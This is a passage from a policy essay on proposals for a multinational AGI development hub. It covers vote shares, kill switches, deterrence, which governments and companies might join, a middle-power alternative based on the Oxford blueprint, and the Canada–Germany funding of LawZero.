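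Hardly anything in the table protects countries outside the project. MacAskill and Hadshar want those countries to receive large benefits and credible reassurance about their sovereignty, partly because frightened governments might steal the weights or attack the data centres. They don't want a global democracy to run the project, because they think the United States would refuse to give up so much power and the gain would be small. Going from one ruler to a coalition representing 100 million people increases the number of people represented 100 million times, while going from that coalition to the whole world increases it less than 100 times. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

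The arithmetic concerns the range of moral views in charge, and it is little help in judging what the excluded countries would suffer. A government can represent a wide range of views at home and still exploit foreigners. The survey is a better argument, though it measures what people tell pollsters, not how their governments would vote on a hub's board.

MacAskill and Hadshar would also fix each country's voting power. If votes followed population, a country might take over the project after AGI by creating many digital citizens. MacAskill and Hadshar admit that fixed shares could become very disproportionate over time, which is one reason they want the arrangement to be temporary.

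Assurances to outsiders would be more convincing if the members couldn't withdraw them. Aarne and Petrie describe sharing a model through locked chips in other countries. Those countries could use the model privately but could not copy the weights or remove the safety limits, and the developer could not take the model back. A treaty could require the hub to share each new model this way before using it. That would protect outsiders better than a promise, but it relies on the same unproven locks, and a country with few chips would get little use out of the model.

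### Centralised capabilities, decentralised decisions

Brundage thinks people confuse where AI capabilities are with who has power over them. He sees good reasons to put the capabilities in one project and to spread the power over them, so he would do both. CERN does this with particle accelerators. Governments do something similar with electricity companies, which tend towards monopoly and so must accept duties such as serving everyone. He concedes that such attempts sometimes fail.

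In the thought experiment, the distinction holds only as far as physical locks enforce it. CERN's host countries would gain little by seizing a particle accelerator, and an electricity company answers to a government. A country that seized the only superintelligence might gain everything and answer to nobody. Votes and contracts matter a lot before AGI exists, because the host still needs its partners' money, researchers and chip-making machines. Afterwards it may not need them. If the partners stopped selling those machines, it would take years to have an effect, and the data centres would keep running in the meantime.

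This supports Brundage's order of work, which starts with secure chips and data centres. The founders would have to build the division of power into the hardware while the host still needed the other founders, and test it before they trained anything close to AGI.

### Too many vetoes

Every safeguard that lets members stop the host also lets them stop the hub for bad reasons. A member with a secret AI project might vote to stall the hub, which is partly why Brundage suggests the lottery. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which every government has to sign each update to the chips' rules. A government that had secretly broken the locks on its own chips could refuse to sign, and everyone else's chips would then shut down while its own kept running.

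The number of founders needed to use a kill switch matters a lot. Suppose each of the other eight founders would have a 70% chance of daring to act if the United States seized the hub, and each of the nine has a 5% chance every year of wanting to shut the hub down for a selfish or mistaken reason.

| Founders needed to shut down the hub | Chance that enough of the eight act after a seizure | Chance of a wrongful shutdown in a year |
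|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nearly 100% | 37% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 7% |
| 3 | 98.9% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 55% | About 0% |

Three looks like a good choice on these assumptions, which treat the founders as independent. But all eight rely on the United States for trade, and most rely on it for military protection, so they might all back down together. A higher number would also require more of them to notice the seizure and agree on what had happened.

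Aarne and Petrie suggest ways to limit the damage from a disagreement. A majority of governments could extend the old rules if one refused to sign new ones. Chips could also fall back on basic rules that allowed ordinary uses but blocked frontier research, so a dispute would stop the next training run without shutting down hospitals' AI systems. They admit that such a fallback would be very hard to build into early versions.

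### Deterrence from outside

Countries could also protect themselves without relying on the hub's rules. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a counterpart to nuclear deterrence in which states sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage.

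A multi-sovereign version would combine this with a hub. An international organisation would run most frontier compute at a few secure sites and could cut off members that broke the rules. The member states would separately hold off-switches that a large enough minority could use without the organisation's permission. As a last resort, a country could attack the sites, which members would build far from cities for this reason. Unlike the kill switches in MacAskill's plan, an attack would work even if the host had disabled them.

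Every form of deterrence depends on somebody seeing the danger in time. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies the key assumption, which is that there is a level of AI progress other countries can detect and stop before anyone builds systems smarter than people. A hub would make this easier in one way, since everyone would know where the main sites were and many members would have staff there. But if the host had already copied the model to ordinary data centres, other countries would face hundreds of possible targets, many of them near cities.

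The threat also has to be believable. Canada or the Netherlands would be very unlikely to bomb Virginia, so the countries most able to deter an American seizure are Russia and China, which are not among the founding members in MacAskill's proposal. Aarne and Petrie describe a shared veto over chips as a less violent form of the same deterrence. Including Russia and China in such a veto might make an attack less likely, but the United States would have to let its main rivals help decide whether American data centres could run.

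## Who would join, and a hub without the United States or China

Safeguards against an American takeover of the hub can work only if the United States signs the treaty that contains them. By early December 2026, no government had offered to put its frontier AI research under joint control. The table shows what each party could gain from a hub and what it would have to give up.

| Party | Gains | Gives up | Position in late 2026 |
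|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Foreign money and researchers, a secure chip supply | The freedom to decide alone, part of the profits | Rejects global control of AI |
| China | Advanced chips, a view of American work from inside | Its own frontier models | Rejects a slowdown, leads its own organisation |
| Leading companies | Public money, an end to the race | Independence, and the frontier itself for those without a contract | Ask for standards or a slower pace |
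| US allies | Guaranteed access, a say in major decisions | A choice of suppliers, some of their leverage over chips | Ask for oversight, fund small projects |

### What would bring the United States in

MacAskill's plan for Forethought gives the United States several reasons to join. Partners would share the cost. A joint project would reassure foreign researchers who might hesitate to help build AGI if it would leave one country wholly dominant. It might also attract top American researchers who would be reluctant to work for their own government, and make them more willing to accept tight security. The partners could give the project priority for advanced chips, persuade ASML and TSMC to expand production, and stop selling to countries that broke the rules.

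He also lists threats. Besides withholding chip-making equipment, allies could forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects or close their markets to American AI products. Some countries might threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war. Others could start a rival project, an "Airbus for AGI", and threaten to cut corners on safety or sell its model weights to China. They could also buy as many chips as possible and promise to use them only in an international project.

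MacAskill accepts that many of these moves are far from likely today. He expects governments to behave differently if they believe that AGI is close and that superintelligence would follow, because they would then risk losing all their power. He also thinks the threats need not be very credible, since his plan would require little of the United States. That seems only partly right. The United States would run the project from day to day, but few presidents would consider it a small request to put half the data centres abroad and give eight other governments access to kill switches.

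Much depends on what American leaders believe. If they expect AI to be like electricity or the internet, MacAskill expects sharing the cost to be one of the hub's main attractions. If they foresee an intelligence explosion, they would concede much more to get a deal, and the allies' threats would be more plausible. He thinks a hub is more likely if leaders foresee an intelligence explosion, but that they are more likely to hold the first view.

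The incentives look weak for leaders who see AI as an ordinary technology. Private companies already pay for nearly all American AI development, so an offer to share the cost saves the government little. Washington can also secure its chip supply without giving anyone votes. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains, including chips and minerals. Australia, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, four of MacAskill's nine founders, belong to it, but membership gives them no say over how American companies develop AI.

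The US government is publicly hostile to global governance of AI. On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). A day later his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN that rapid progress did not justify constraining AI with new global governance structures, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, which retells a Wall Street Journal report. These statements concern rules for everyone, and a hub that the United States controlled would be a different offer, but nobody in the administration has asked for one.

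### What China would want

MacAskill would invite China to join, but not as a founder, because he presumes that Washington would not accept it as one. He leaves Taiwan off the list of founders partly to make Chinese membership more likely. As a member, China could buy frontier chips, which American export controls have long restricted, and would probably learn more about the most powerful American project than it could by spying.

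In return, China would have to stop training frontier models outside a project in which the United States held 52% of the votes. Beijing already describes calls for a slowdown as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and this treaty would make that dominance law. The chips would be worth less to China because it could not use them for the largest training runs without permission. A hub in which China and the United States had equal votes might appeal more to China, but it would be harder to win support for in Washington.

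The United States and China are discussing AI, but their talks are less ambitious than a joint project. On 20 September senior officials pledged further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. After Trump and Xi met later that month, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported. After the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to the Chinese account, AI should always stay under human control. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement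 in the written statements.

An incident channel and vague guardrails could eventually lead to something like Plan A, in which each country keeps its own companies and checks the other's. They are not steps towards a hub, because neither government has offered to share compute, researchers or secrets.

Some reports say that countries must choose between Pax Silica and the China-led World AI Cooperation Organization. If that division hardened, a worldwide hub would have to bring together two blocs with separate supply chains. For now the division is incomplete. Kenya and South Africa belong to China's organisation, but in September both also signed a call for AI oversight started by Norway and Finland.

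### What the companies have asked for

The heads of the leading companies want other developers to follow common rules, but none of the proposals below includes a joint project. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, Altman called for common standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of frontier models, and for fast reporting of incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems that let states assess frontier models. In the summer, Hassabis proposed an American standards body.

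Two of the three were previously more favourable to the idea. In May 2023 Altman and two OpenAI colleagues described two ways to coordinate the development of superintelligence, one of which was for governments to set up a project that many existing efforts would become part of. In 2025 Hassabis spoke in favour of a "CERN for AGI" in interviews. Both were talking about the future in general terms, when supporting the idea would have required nothing of their companies. As the subject became urgent, they moved to proposals that leave their companies independent.

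Their interests explain this well enough. MacAskill's hub would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and all other companies would have to leave the frontier. Suppose five companies have equal chances of winning a single contract that would double the winner's profits. Each company's expected profit from frontier AI would then fall to 40% of what it is now (2 ÷ 5). Losing companies could buy shares in the project, but those shares carry no votes. Giving contracts to several companies would reduce the resistance but would also bring some of the rivalry inside the hub.

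Employees might be easier to persuade than shareholders. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 of them signed a statement in July asking for tools that could hold every company to the same rules at the same time. A hub with a ban would do that, but so would a verified speed limit.

Smaller developers have a different worry. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, objected when Amodei asked the US government to relax antitrust law so that companies could cooperate on safety. CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports that Gomez said a few Silicon Valley companies should not set the standards and then shut out those behind them. The objection would be stronger against a hub that gave one of those companies a legal monopoly.

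### What the allies learned in June

American allies have the most to gain from a hub because the US government can quickly cut off their access to American models, as it did in 2026. In June Anthropic said it would give governments and institutions in 15 partner countries access to Mythos, its most advanced model. Less than two weeks later the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. The government later lifted the restrictions, but *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) calls the episode a stark reminder of how much foreign access depends on Washington's whims.

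A treaty that guaranteed access would help with this problem, and MacAskill's would also let allies block major decisions. But some allies need a treaty more than others. The Netherlands has ASML and could perhaps bargain for access by itself. New Zealand has no comparable asset, so it would gain much more from a founder's seat. Countries with strong leverage may prefer to keep it rather than commit it to a joint project that Washington controls.

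### A small club or the United Nations

MacAskill prefers a project led by a small group of democracies to one led by the United Nations. He expects a small group to agree faster, as one did over Intelsat, and to make fewer concessions to authoritarian governments. A stalemate in the Security Council also couldn't stop the project. He concedes that a UN project would have more legitimacy and be more likely to include China, and that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict.

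The diplomacy of 2026 supports his doubts about the UN. The United States, which has most of the compute, used the General Assembly to reject global control, and it has a veto in the Security Council. The same diplomacy offers less support for his alternative, because a small club would also need US consent. Pax Silica does suggest that Washington likes small groups when it can lead them without sharing decisions. A club is therefore the more realistic of the two, though adding votes to it would be the hard part.

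Middle powers could get around this problem by starting a project without the United States or China. They could then use the project to bargain with the United States or to avoid depending on it.

### The Oxford blueprint

The most detailed case for such a project is the November 2025 blueprint from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Its 29 co-authors, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, come mostly from universities and policy institutes in Europe and Canada. They say that without such a project, middle powers that adopt American or Chinese AI give foreign states the power to copy their data, degrade their service or cut them off, while those that refuse it fall behind economically and militarily.

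Pooling makes sense because training a model costs about the same whether it serves ten million people or a billion. Countries that train one model together therefore save most of what they would have spent on separate ones. The cost of running a model rises with the number of people who use it, so each country can pay for its own use.

A hub without the United States or China would start with few AI chips. The blueprint counts chips in units of one Nvidia H100, using Epoch AI's data on known clusters in October 2025. The United States had 1,079,000, China 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 together 79,000, about 7% of the American figure. The EU has larger plans, and wants five gigafactories with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If all 500,000 chips matched the H100 and were used only for one training run, they would reach MacAskill's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in about two months,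 a fifth of the time a single site would need. But researchers and firms expect to use these machines for their own work, and spreading one training run over five sites makes it less efficient.

Nearly all of these chips would be American designs, and the blueprint assumes that members can keep buying them. The US government could stop sales to a hub it disliked, as it stopped foreign access to Mythos. The project would therefore need leverage over chip-making equipment from the start.

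The blueprint's talent figure is less encouraging than it sounds. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. That total includes people who left home decades ago and have careers, families and shares in California. Citations are also a poor measure of who can run a very large training project. The blueprint proposes to "call home" leading researchers by offering high salaries and a responsible mission, which may attract some of them. The figure does give some weight to one of MacAskill's threats, a ban on working for American projects, which would affect many people if their home countries could enforce it.

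### Whether the money would be enough

The blueprint projects what a leading training run and a leading cluster will cost.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

These numbers already look too low. If the growth since Colossus has held, the leading cluster in December 2026 has about $24 billion of hardware, more than the blueprint projects for 2028. The blueprint warns that its figures are unreliable and mentions that Amodei expected training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026. It expected American companies to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and China to spend nearly $100 billion, but worldwide investment has since grown to close to $1 trillion a year.

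Even so, middle powers could afford the hardware together. If the cost of the leading cluster keeps doubling every year, it will reach about $94 billion at the end of 2028. Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Italy, Canada, Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands together produce roughly $26 trillion a year, so the cluster would cost about 0.35% of their combined output. It would cost nearly 2% of Germany's output alone, and about 4% of Canada's. This supports the claim that no middle power can stay at the frontier by itself but a group might.

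To run a frontier programme, the hub would have to pay for staff, electricity, failed experiments and a new cluster every year or so, as well as its first cluster. Its members would have to approve several times the €10–12 billion a year in the Centre for Future Generations' plan, which no government has funded either.

Like the Centre for Future Generations, the blueprint cites DeepSeek's success with fewer resources, and it proposes that the hub bet on new methods instead of scale. This is risky because companies with ten times as many chips are also looking for methods that need less computing power.

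A project slightly behind the frontier would have to compete with models that anyone can download for free. The blueprint estimates that open models trail closed ones by more than six months in general and by about three months for certain abilities. A hub half a year behind the frontier would therefore give its members little they couldn't already get. The blueprint argues in response that licences restrict some uses, and that governments may stop companies from releasing the weights of dangerous models. June's events make the second point more convincing. A government can block the release of future models, although nobody can withdraw those that countries have already downloaded.

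### Principles without votes

The blueprint lists five principles for governing the partnership:

- a few central sites, fewer than the number of member countries, with some compute spread among members;
- fair sharing of costs and benefits, including contributions of chips, data or staff instead of money;
- a commitment to responsible AI, partly to attract researchers;
- quick decisions by appointed managers, under the oversight of member states;
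- research bets on promising methods instead of an attempt to match American scale.

It leaves vote shares and the decision threshold to the founding members. That is understandable in a short memo meant to bring governments together, but these are the choices most likely to divide them. The principle of quick decisions also conflicts with oversight when the managers want a larger training run and some members think it unsafe. A high threshold would protect the cautious members but could stall the project.

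Dividing the votes should be easier than in a hub with the United States, because no member would dominate. If the nine countries above had votes in proportion to their economies, Germany would have about 19%, Japan 16% and the Netherlands, the smallest, 5%. The three largest together would have about half, so they would usually need a fourth partner even for ordinary decisions. No member would have a veto alone, but Germany and Japan together could block a two-thirds vote with 35%. The Netherlands might still ask for more than 5%, because it is home to ASML.

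### LawZero, a small real case

Canada and Germany have already pooled money for one AI project. In September 2026 they announced up to C$300 million for LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that Bengio founded in 2025. Canada is providing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. Only seven months earlier, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) had mentioned LawZero just as possible joint work.

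LawZero is developing "Scientist AI", which would explain its reasoning and base its answers on evidence, without goals of its own. Companies now mostly build agents that pursue goals. Scientist AI's developers hope to use it as a guardrail for other companies' models and as a research tool. LawZero (2026) announced that the money will pay for researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada. The ministers talked about sovereignty as much as safety. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, praised AI built "on Canadian terms", and his German counterpart spoke of strengthening technological sovereignty.

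C$300 million is a little over US$200 million, less than half of the blueprint's estimated cost of one leading training run in 2025, so LawZero isn't a frontier project. The two countries are pooling only money. The computers will be in Canada, and nobody has promised to stop other AI work.

The governments don't run it either. A January announcement by LawZero (2026) lists six directors: Bengio; Maria Eitel, the board's chair and the founder of the Nike Foundation; the historian Yuval Noah Harari; Valérie Pisano, head of the Quebec AI institute Mila; John Rose, formerly of Rolls-Royce; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. None of them represents Canada or Germany. A separate advisory council includes former prime ministers of Sweden and New Zealand. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that LawZero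 chose to be a non-profit to protect itself from market and government pressure.

Canada and Germany fund LawZero without voting on its decisions, which is nearly the opposite of Intelsat, where members that paid more had more votes. This arrangement suits a research project of LawZero's size, since two ministries would be poor judges of a new kind of AI, and they can stop paying if they dislike the results. It would not suit a hub that built superintelligence, because six unelected board members would then hold enormous power. If LawZero succeeds and grows, Canada and Germany will have to decide whether they still want to pay without voting.

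### What governments asked for in autumn 2026

On 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when AI reached agreed levels of capability. The call does not mention joint development or a slowdown.

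The list of signatories shows how far a coalition for a hub would have to go. Of MacAskill's nine founders, only Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands signed. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were missing. The blueprint's partnership could hardly do without Britain, France and Japan. Their absence doesn't mean opposition, but they are pursuing their own plans. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during his country's G20 presidency, and Macron has proposed pooling compute.

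Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has called for a world institution independent of the AI companies. He compares it to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. Solomon discussed this "technology stability board" with G7 ministers on 22 September and said it would test models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The board did not exist at that point. Carney also raised AI with Xi Jinping on 17 November, but Canada's account of the meeting includes no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026).

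Solomon came closer to proposing a hub in an October speech in London, where he called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build AI as well as govern it, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). LawZero is the only such effort to build AI so far.

Analysts disagree about how much middle powers should commit to a joint project. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but that together they can preserve meaningful technological independence. Winter-Levy treats pooling as one option among several. The right choice depends on how fast the frontier moves and how much better the best models are than cheap alternatives. Controlling a supply-chain bottleneck helps in almost every case, and helps most when AI poses the greatest threat to middle powers.

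If cheap models are nearly as good as the best ones, members of a joint frontier project would gain little from building their own. If the best models are far ahead because compute drives progress, members would badly need their own model but be least able to build it. A hub would be most worthwhile if the gap came from secrets or political restrictions that a well-funded group could overcome. Governments don't know which of these cases they will face, so protecting their position in the chip supply chain seems the better first investment, and it would strengthen a hub later.

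### Another racer

A middle-power hub could also make the race more dangerous. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, adding a third team of equal standing to a two-team race shrinks the leader's average lead from 1/3 of the capability range to 1/4. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the risk of disaster rises from 67% to 75% at full enmity, and from 42% to 53% at an enmity of 0.5.

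In this model, a project that everyone knows to be far behind changes nothing, because the leader worries only about the runner-up. A middle-power hub would start in that position, with 7% of the American compute, but the danger would grow as it caught up. The blueprint calls for the partnership to "track or even surpass" the frontier and predicts that it would strengthen members' armed forces, which are the aims of a racer. MacAskill's threat of an "Airbus for AGI" has the same drawback, because it frightens Washington only if the project really might cut corners on safety.

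The blueprint suggests that a responsible project would make others compete on safety to attract scarce researchers. Anthropic hoped its "race to the top" would have a similar effect, but Amodei has since concluded that this was not enough. A hub without the compute to lead would have even less influence over its rivals.

The hub's founders could use its charter to reduce the danger. They could commit the hub to keeping its models less capable than the best one already in use elsewhere, which would protect members from a cut-off without pushing the frontier forward. They could also promise to accept any verified limit that the United States and China both adopted. These commitments would weaken the hub's bargaining power, because nobody would fear a project that had promised never to lead.

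LawZero's guardrails avoid most of this problem, since a tool that monitors other developers' models can be useful whoever is ahead. To have much effect, though, the tool would have to work on American and Chinese frontier models, and Canada and Germany can't make the developers of those models use it.
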